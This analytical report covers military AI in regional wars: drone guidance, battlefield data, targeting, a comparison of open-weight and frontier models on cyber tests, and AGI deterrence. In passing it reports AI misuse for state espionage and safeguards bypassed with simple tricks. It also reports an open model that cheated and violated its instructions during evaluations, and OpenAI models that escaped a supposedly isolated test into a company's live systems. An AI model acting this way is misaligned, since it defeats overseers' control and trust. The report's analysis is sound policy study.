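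The Molniya is a foam-and-plywood aircraft that volunteers first built in their garages, and the state paid for mass production once it had worked at the front. It cost about $300 at first, or about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. All the mass-produced versions carry a basic homing program. After the operator picks a target, the program follows a moving, high-contrast patch in the picture, but it cannot identify what the patch is. The better-known Lancet costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched some 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. These figures show which weapon Russia could afford to use in bulk, but they don't show which works better because they count launches rather than hits.

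Manufacturers' claims about the expensive systems deserve skepticism. Reports say the upgraded Lancet chooses weak points on its targets. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, published footage of a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. Another Russian firm, Kronshtadt, had been advertising drone swarms since 2021. Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

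The V2U is harder to dismiss. Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured examples found a computer able to run recognition software but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drone. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, with civilian casualties. Her study from about a year earlier had found no real autonomy on the battlefield. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Neither account gives a hit rate.

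Sceptics have good grounds too. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone called Tyuvik that homes in by itself, but only after its operator has chosen the target. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called this kind of capability "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In November 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told a Russian state news agency that a neural network can recognise a vehicle, but an experienced pilot can work out from indirect signs where one is hiding. Life.ru, a state-funded outlet, carried his remarks in *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (2026). Still, a drone designer would have little reason to invent this limitation.

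A better model might be able to read those signs, such as tracks that stop at a hedge. If such a model can fit on board, F could be well above A for this task, even in a small drone.

### Footage as the scarce ingredient

The size of the model has mattered less in Ukraine than what developers train it on. A volunteer team called Avengers, later part of the defence ministry, began in 2022 with pictures from roadside cameras. Those pictures lost most of their value when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, because drones filmed the remaining fighting from other heights and angles. The team wrote common rules for labelling images and built a large shared dataset. It also keeps a separate test set of tanks in different colours, under nets and in bushes. Outside companies can train on selected parts of the main dataset inside a protected system without taking the footage away.

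Avengers found that several small models, each trained for one type of drone or satellite image, were much more accurate than a single large, comprehensive model. The comparison was with the large vision models of the time, so the result may not hold for later ones. The small models also need frequent retraining to keep up with new decoys and camouflage.

India or Pakistan can download the vision software, much of which is open source, but neither has years of recent combat footage to train it on. They might be able to get some from Ukraine, which by March 2026 was giving allies controlled access to its battlefield data (Kasapoglu, *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, 2026). *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026) reports that Russia had begun its own large-scale collection of video, flight data and strike results by 2025. Even with footage from the war in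 Ukraine, India or Pakistan would still need pictures of a neighbour's tanks in that neighbour's terrain.

### Sorting intelligence

Analysts collect far more than they can read. Ukraine's Delta system, a shared digital map of the battlefield, receives tens of terabytes a day. The Griselda program transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out names and places, and puts the results on the map. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, told CSIS that the program cuts human labour by 99 per cent. Even if he is right, the military gain depends on whether the remaining analysts find targets they would have missed, and whether anybody can strike them in time.

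The boldest figure comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni of the Indian Army, who said that AI allowed 94 per cent targeting accuracy during Operation Sindoor, India's campaign against Pakistan in May 2025. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the system combined live feeds from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of historical data to follow Pakistani movements. Sahni also said it shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*.

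The 94 per cent figure comes from a belligerent, and without knowing how often the army located targets correctly before, we can't tell whether the tools improved on that rate. A correct location also doesn't guarantee a hit. Whatever the tools achieved in May, they did so without the army's own military language model. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that the model was still about six months from working in October 2025.

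Israel's public record is similar. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in June 2025 that AI had helped to sift data when choosing targets for that month's attack on Iran. But Israel had other advantages, including drones that agents had smuggled into Iran and a much stronger air force. Nobody has shown how much worse the strikes would have gone with human analysts and ordinary databases. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. The number of people marked is a poor measure of the program's value, because a long list can contain many mistakes.

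### Planning and logistics

Militaries have made the most use of frontier models in planning. In the leading case, the United States used Claude and Maven to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within a day. Claude also had some part in the American operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, but Grantland and colleagues note that the details remain unconfirmed.

A thousand targets is the total output, and planners with older software might have managed several hundred, though there is no public comparison. The benefit also depends on having the means to strike the targets. The United States had the aircraft, missiles and tankers to act on such a list, but a regional air force that can fly 60 strike sorties a day would gain little from the last 900 entries and might gain more from choosing the best 60.

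Ukraine and Russia have planned operations with tools narrower than a frontier model. Russian units use one program to extract coordinates from drone video, another to calculate artillery fire and a third for maps. Ukraine's Lyutyi long-range drone, which reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, follows a route that can have more than 1,000 waypoints, and its onboard software helps it navigate through jamming. A successful raid combines AI with the work of many people. One operator told CSIS that analysts he has never met send him a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages, and he described flying the final approach by hand.

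There is almost no combat evidence that AI improves logistics. Sareen's *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* includes predictive logistics among India's uses of AI in May 2025, but a four-day conflict is a poor test of a supply system. In December 2022, the US Government Accountability Office found that after about twenty years of effort the US services had made limited progress in predicting when equipment would break, and had not consistently tracked whether the predictions helped.

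### Air defence

Ukraine's Zvook network detects aircraft by sound. Each station has a microphone, a curved acoustic mirror and a computer about as big as a shoebox, and costs around $500. A neural network first separates drones and missiles from cars, birds and people, then identifies the type. A station can detect drones up to 4.8 kilometres away, and a warning usually reaches Delta within 12 seconds. When a new drone appears, the team needs about a week to gather enough recordings to train the neural network to recognise it.

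A Zvook station with a range of 4.8 kilometres covers about 72 square kilometres, so monitoring 20,000 square kilometres would take at least 280 stations. Tripling that number to allow for overlap would bring the hardware cost to about $420,000, far less than the cost of a single Patriot interceptor. The military benefit is also fairly clear, since Ukraine can leave many radars off until Zvook detects something, which makes them harder for Russia to find. The system's 1.6 per cent false-positive rate comes from CSIS's research in Ukraine, not from an independent trial.

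*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), a study of launches and interceptions on the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua, reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. By late September Ukraine's success rate against the jet-powered drones was 55 per cent, according to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). These figures reflect engine speed, production and the supply of trained crews, and none of them isolates the effect of AI.

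Israel claimed an 86 per cent success rate against Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025. Its defences rely on automated tracking and software that selects which missiles to engage, but also on costly interceptors, years of practice and American help. The shield is older than large language models, so it did not require them.

### Purchased drones in the Caucasus and South Asia

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 is the standard example of a regional army winning with imported weapons. Human pilots flew Azerbaijan's Turkish TB2 drones, found the targets and guided bombs onto them with a laser. Its Israeli Harop munitions could home in on a radar's emissions or let an operator choose a target through a camera. Azerbaijan also sent old An-2 biplanes as decoys to make Armenian air defences reveal their positions. The campaign is strong evidence for the value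 of imported drones and good tactics, but no public evidence shows that machine learning contributed much.

India had some of the same weapons in May 2025. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) lists Israeli Harops and Harpys, Polish Warmates and the Indian Nagastra-1 among the drones India sent into Pakistan in three waves. They seem to have done little damage to air defences. Basrur, writing for an Indian think tank, describes Harop attacks on four air-defence sites that destroyed one radar. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of systems neutralised "almost negligible" compared with the number of drones launched.

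India's Press Information Bureau gives a more favourable account, saying the air force bypassed and jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes. If that is right, the success came from jamming and aircraft, again with no measured contribution from AI. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) warns that unprecedented disinformation still obscures what happened, so neither India's account nor the low count deserves much confidence. If the low count is roughly right, the weapons that worked for Azerbaijan in 2020 did far less for India in 2025 against a better-prepared opponent.

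### Owning a system and using it well

Acquiring drones and modules is easier than using them well, so counting them can overstate their military value. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made the general argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs, especially if it has no commercial use to share the expense, and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Forces that experiment, define their main task broadly and have fewer entrenched habits find reorganising easier. Many armies can therefore acquire a cheap innovation that requires major reorganisation while only a few benefit from it, and those few may not include the previous military leaders. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz expected uses that build on commercial technology to spread fast and give the first user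 only a short lead.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli concluded that fears of drones spreading rapidly were greatly exaggerated. They looked at loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt them. Besides the aircraft, an army needs secure communications, bases, maintenance crews, and analysts to interpret the video, and must fit all of these into the rest of its operations.

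They returned to the subject with Antonio Calcara and two other colleagues in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). The paper uses Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh to test the common beliefs that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones and make close combat obsolete. It describes a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces. On this view, Armenia lost to an opponent that was better at the whole contest.

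Later wars contradict part of the 2016 article's argument. Volunteers in garages designed a drone that the state then produced in the thousands, and Ukraine built 2 million drones in a year. Cheap airframes and commercial electronics removed much of the manufacturing barrier, though Kronshtadt's troubles suggest that it remains for large drones.

The argument about infrastructure has held up much better. Ukraine's gains rest on Delta, a labelled archive of footage, frequent retraining and schools that teach new equipment quickly. Bondar considers private drone schools one of the most important reasons for Russia's progress, because they keep operators and engineers in constant contact. Even a good supplier's equipment may not suit the battlefield. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and Russian jamming defeated them. Its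 staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement. Small Wars Journal (2025) similarly argues that India brought advanced platforms into service without the doctrine and networks to match, while Pakistan intercepted Indian communications and disabled drones electronically.

The evidence is mixed on whether drones have revolutionised war. Interceptor drones, jet engines, jammers and fibre-optic cable all fit the pattern of hiding and finding that the 2022 article describes, and Kasapoglu still called the battlefield largely static in March 2026. Drones clearly haven't given attackers an easy advantage, but they have helped a country with fewer soldiers hold off a larger one for years. That narrows the gap between weaker and stronger sides more than the article allowed for.

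This objection weakens the claim that buying AI is enough, but it does little to show that armies need a frontier model. A force that never retrains a $100 module would probably waste a better system too. The exception is AI that supplies the missing skill itself. The guidance module did this for pilots by raising a beginner's hit rate close to or above an expert's. If a frontier model could do the same for a weak planning staff, or label the footage that Avengers needed volunteers to label, the armies least able to adopt AI would gain the most from it.

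### The value that nobody has measured

The AI with the best evidence so far of changing results in combat is small and cheap, and uses no frontier model. In terminal guidance, nearly all the value is available without one, because nobody has fielded a frontier alternative. It is less accurate to describe this AI as "purchased and open". In 2024, 96 per cent of the drones Ukraine's forces used were made in Ukraine, and India and Russia also built much of their military AI at home. All three relied to varying degrees on foreign chips or published software, which they adapted themselves. A regional rival that only imports finished weapons should expect to gain less than Ukraine did.

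F remains unknown. Most of the Ukrainian hit rates date from 2024 and 2025, when no general-purpose frontier model was flying a drone or running a brigade's plans, so they cannot show how much one would have added. At the pace implied by Mozilla's figures, the best closed models can now complete tasks more than ten times as long as they could in early 2025. In the one large campaign where a frontier model is known to have helped choose targets, the side using it also had overwhelming air power and faced an opponent without comparable AI. There has not yet been a war between two evenly matched neighbours in which one had a frontier model and the other had an open-weight model a few months older.

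## Where access to the best models would still matter in a regional war

The case for paying for the best model depends on the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy (2026) calls the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. For now, that case rests on tests and forecasts.

### Four possible worlds

The Carnegie Endowment study combines the size of the premium with the speed of progress at the frontier. Fast progress and a large premium produce what it calls Chokepoint World. In this scenario, a few companies build systems that nobody can easily copy, partly because they have learned to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy expects security agencies to press for restrictions as models gain cyber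 and military abilities far beyond those of Anthropic's Mythos, though some allied government agencies might keep access. A state's best protection is to control something the producers need. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, but Pakistan and Iran have nothing comparable.

In Adopt for Advantage, the first of the other three worlds, progress is slow and the gap small, so a downloaded model stays useful for years and the army that fits it best into its daily work gains most. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the gap small. Everybody can still get a good model, but an army that takes a year to approve one loses much of the benefit. In Tiered Access, progress is slow and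 the gap large. A state cannot download anything close to the best model, but it has time to bargain for access, and the model it falls back on becomes outdated slowly.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, and open models trail closed ones by L months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. With Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5, the ratio is 1.7. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 3. The advantage of closed models can therefore grow even if open models fall no further behind in months. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht predicts that it will grow, because American companies can use their best models to build the next ones and can stop competitors from doing the same.

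A state's need for the best models may also depend on the task. An open model is already good enough for translating intercepts, but the gap between open models and the best ones has been much larger for hacking.

### The July test of Kimi K3

Cyber operations are the clearest current case, because governments test models for hacking ability and at least one state has used AI to hack on a large scale. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the AI's findings because it sometimes invented them. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details.

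In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

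The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 (previous best open model) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to the most serious outcome, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
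| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was far behind, but it completed an attack in one of ten attempts, which matters because only closed models had done so before. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real military one. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers had built in a working attack route, and the model began with a foothold inside. The testers could run only a few of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

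They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A ministry that rents such a model gets it with the safeguards on, so the model may refuse to help with an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting one. The table therefore overstates the advantage in attack that a paying customer has over a state that downloads an open-weight model. It better describes the advantage of a producer state that can have the safeguards removed.

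### What changed after July

The July comparison was soon out of date, because Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete working attacks without human help, an ability that Anthropic says first appeared in its own Mythos Preview in April. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but others have found GLM-5.3 dangerous too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that it could compromise six recent releases of the Firefox browser in controlled tests, using about $1,000 of computing. This was easier than finding an unknown flaw,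 because Firefox's maker had already published fixes, though users had not yet received them.

The frontier advanced in the meantime, so Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Earlier tests suggest that the lag has shortened. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 6 to 10 months for much of 2025. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 did about as well on seventy short tasks, from novice to expert level, as closed models released four months before it. On the long network attack, it matched a model nearly seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found its cyber ability equal to that of a model released four months earlier. Barry's higher figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a different index, so it does not show that the lag has grown again.

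Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models closest to it. A poorer state could make nearly twice as many attempts for the same money.

But a model that scores well may still violate its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular recorded some successful multistage attacks by GLM-5.3 and, in separate evaluations, violations of its instructions. A government that wanted to disable one military network without affecting a nearby hospital would care about the violations as much as the successes.

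Developers may also choose to keep open models behind the frontier in hacking. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI that generates malicious software and restrict tools that look for security flaws. If other developers follow Moonshot and the draft becomes law, open models could fall behind in hacking while staying close to the frontier in most other work.

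### When both neighbours have the same model

A regional army does not fight the frontier. It fights a neighbour, whose model may be just as old. Let V(a) be the value of a model that is a months behind the best, and V(b) the value of the enemy's model, b months behind. Each side's premium is measured from V(0), but the advantage in the war is

V(a) − V(b)

The scores on the simulated network allow a rough comparison. If India and Pakistan had both been running Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, each would have been 11.5 steps behind the leading American models and level with the other. If one had still been using GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, it would have been 6 steps behind its rival. A month's delay in approving a download could therefore have put one side behind the other by about half the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models.

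Even when both sides have equally capable models, the side with more of its economy and armed forces online has more to lose. If a new model helps attackers more than defenders, both sides become more vulnerable at once.

If both neighbours rent frontier models, they are equal only while their suppliers treat them alike. India would probably rent from American companies and Pakistan might rent from Chinese ones, so any gap between the two countries would largely depend on how American and Chinese models compare. If both used the same company, that company or its government could cut one of them off during a crisis. Safeguards on rented models would probably push both countries towards downloaded models for attack, leaving rented ones more useful for defence.

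Inequality is greatest when only one side has a producer state's best model. Anthropic came close to creating this situation in June 2026, when it extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. A partner whose rival was not on the list had a model its rival could not buy, but Washington's June directive ended that access in less than two weeks. The advantage would last longer if a producer state used its own models on behalf of an ally. The ally would then benefit from models without safeguards, and perhaps from unreleased ones.

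On the July scores, such a side would have been 11.5 steps ahead of an enemy running Kimi K3. The enemy could expect an open model of similar ability four to seven months later, but India and Pakistan fought for only four days in May 2025, and Israel and Iran for twelve days that June. The lead could easily outlast a war like these. It could also disappear before the next one, unless the leading side has meanwhile found flaws that its enemy has not repaired.

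### Whether defenders need the best model

Leicht argues that a state needs AI as good as its adversary's to defend itself effectively. He expects attackers to have nearly the best AI because they can steal models, bypass the safeguards on rented ones or download open ones. He says research consistently finds that stronger models are more effective at both attack and defence, though he accepts that the balance between the two is uncertain.

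His standard is lower than it first sounds. If Pakistan's hackers use a downloaded model, India needs an equally good one, which it can also download. India would need the best model only if Pakistan had it, perhaps from a patron or through a commercial account that the supplier had failed to spot.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI-assisted attacks so far have exploited familiar failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Much defensive work, including sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are urgent, does not need a frontier model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for a poor state, spending on basic security almost certainly buys more protection than training a model. That is surely right, but renting a model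 is a more realistic alternative than training one. They also do not think an older model is enough, and call it "a floor, not parity".

The claim that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security has looked weaker since GLM-5.3. An organisation that installs every update on the day it comes out can still be exposed to flaws that nobody has reported or that have no fix yet. Good passwords and separate networks limit the damage from such flaws but do not remove them.

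Other people's access to the best models gives users of common software some protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. When a company fixes its browser, users in Lahore can install the same update as users in Boston.

Nobody abroad will search a country's own air-defence network or tax system for flaws. If an enemy gets a copy of that software and has the best model to examine it, the defenders must find the flaws first with whatever model they can run. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that past cyber crises show middle powers are stronger together, but few ministries would share their air-defence code even with a friendly country. South Korea's planned security model could be worth having to find these flaws, even if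 it never matches Mythos.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in a test that OpenAI believed was isolated, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. The incident shows that an open model can help a defender against stronger attackers, but the attackers had already got in, and a technology company has far better staff than most ministries.

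### Intelligence and weapons research

A frontier model would plausibly be more useful than a good open one for intelligence work, because the best models are furthest ahead on long, complicated tasks. It might read six months of intercepts, fuel purchase records and satellite reports and notice that a neighbour was preparing to attack, while an older model would only translate the intercepts. This is a forecast, since no public study compares frontier and open models in intelligence work.

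A state that rents access to a model would struggle to get this benefit, because it would have to send its most secret material to a foreign company or persuade the company to install the model on the state's own secure servers. A producer state's agencies do not have to send their secrets abroad, but both kinds of state would need analysts to check the model's conclusions.

The case that access to the best models would matter for weapons research rests almost entirely on forecasts. Leicht expects attackers to use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further and predicts that access to AI capabilities will overwhelmingly determine geopolitical outcomes, especially once AI has automated most AI research. These forecasts concern future models and are little help in judging what a design bureau in Tehran or Seoul would gain today from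 using the best model instead of one six months older.

At the current pace, access to the best models would probably add little to large weapons projects. A new missile or fighter takes years to develop, and a design bureau whose models are always six months behind the best still has good ones for most of that time. It also needs materials, factories and test ranges. A six-month lag matters more for software that armies rewrite every few weeks, such as the programs that guide drones through jamming. If the best models began to compress years of research into months, the lag would become serious for large projects too.

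### What would show that the premium had become decisive

A sudden change of access in the middle of a war would be stronger evidence that the best models matter than a victory by the side with the better model, since that side may also have better aircraft, as the United States did against Iran. For example, a supplier might cut off one of two evenly matched neighbours. If that country's networks began to fail or its own cyberattacks stopped working within days, while its forces and staff stayed the same, the loss of the model would be the most likely explanation, especially if restoring access reversed the damage.

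Governments could learn a good deal before any war by adding live defenders to their simulated networks and running four contests:

| Attackers' model | Defenders' model | Result if the premium is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Defenders usually hold |
| Best | Open | Defenders usually lose |
| Open | Best | Defenders hold easily |
| Best | Best | Defenders usually hold again |

If well-trained defenders using an open model held out in the second contest, a state could spend its money on people and repairs. If they lost even in the fourth, a better model would not save them, and the state would need to take its most important systems offline.

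Attackers would also have to disrupt something such as radar or fuel supply for long enough to change a battle before the other side could repair it or fall back on radios and paper.

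## Whether regional competition affects deterrence over AGI

A better model can give a country only a small lead over its neighbour compared with the lead over everyone else that some strategists expect from AGI. If they are right, other governments have a reason to stop an AGI project before it succeeds. The United States and China are the obvious parties to such a standoff. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the two Koreas have no AGI projects, so any effect they have on the standoff must come from something else.

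### How sabotage is supposed to deter

The best-known theory of AGI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It is named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, rivals disable a threatening AI project before it is finished. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which could follow quickly once AI systems can do AI research without human help.

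The argument starts from the claim that AGI could give its owner decisive power, because the owner could invent weapons faster than anyone else. Some weapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure in a single attack, would let the owner subdue opponents without attacking their nuclear forces. Others might defeat the nuclear forces themselves, by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down every missile. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the developer keeps control.

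The next claim is that rivals can detect an attempt to build AGI before it succeeds. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a rival spy on most AI companies.

Rivals can also sabotage the project at modest cost. They might start with espionage, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes come near the top of this escalation ladder, and threats against things unrelated to AI come last. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

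If every government understands all this, none should attempt to dominate the others through AI, because a rival would sabotage the attempt. The paper mostly discusses "superpowers", but it also states that a project can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds it an unacceptable risk, which, taken literally, includes Pakistan.

### What a small state can see and threaten

Critics doubt that even the United States and China could monitor each other well enough for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres misses advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies can report it, or in one of many scattered laboratories. False alarms are just as dangerous. In one of the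 article's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly.

A regional power has fewer satellites and probably no agents inside OpenAI, so it would make both kinds of error more often. It could also be harmed by another country's error. If India bought 100,000 chips for public services, Pakistan could not easily tell whether India was using them to train a dangerous system.

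Credibility is an even bigger obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and a weaker state would have even more reason to hold back. Karl Mueller of RAND observes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that very few states could mount an air attack on AI facilities in the United States.

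Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that sabotage works by disabling the project, so it can deter even if nobody learns who did it. Vague threats can still work, and a state can show it is serious by starting with small attacks and escalating. They do name one red line, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. They say most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

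This is a reasonable answer for China. It helps a small state much less, because escalating requires having stronger measures left to use and enough power to survive the response. Pakistan or Iran might manage one successful covert attack, but neither could credibly threaten to keep escalating until Washington gave in.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough probabilities for deterrence between the United States and China. It puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 per cent on China then delaying American development by at least six months through sabotage, and 60 per cent on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The product is about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but the same structure can usefully be applied to a regional power. If each chance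 were half as large, the product would be 3 per cent. The chance of the United States backing down would probably fall the most, because a conflict with Pakistan does not threaten it with a world war as a conflict with China does.

### The case for leaving regional rivals out

Under MAIM, a great power has no reason to attack regional rivals' existing AI programmes. South Korea trained its A.X K1 model on at most 1,536 chips, while a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000. Destroying a project as small as South Korea's would not change who reaches AGI first.

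These states mostly adopt AI, and adoption threatens no great power's survival. India could use an AI targeting system to kill Pakistani soldiers but not to disarm China. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such adoption as ordinary competition and urge states to field AI-enabled weapons and build drones at home. They also want rivals to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers, so that nobody attacks those data centres by mistake. Nearly every data centre in a regional power should be safe by that standard.

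This case is strong, but it considers regional states only as developers of AI. A state can affect an AGI project in other ways, for example by hosting part of it.

### Data centres within reach of a neighbour's drones

In February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran, starting the first war in which a state is known to have attacked a major cloud company's data centres. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it, according to an Amazon statement reported by Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted the company. Cloud companies divide each region into zones that are meant to fail independently, so that customers can switch to another zone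 if one goes down. The strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE at once. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services went down.

The damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

The Emirates' much larger AI project escaped damage, but Iran made clear that it was a possible target. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map showing the site's location, which was not public. Reuters confirmed that the map was right in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops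 and which Iran attacked during the war.

Reuters' sources said the UAE now expects to spread most of the campus across the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military data, blast-resistant concrete, and air defences. The first phase should go ahead with some extra protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how much the changes would raise costs or delay construction.

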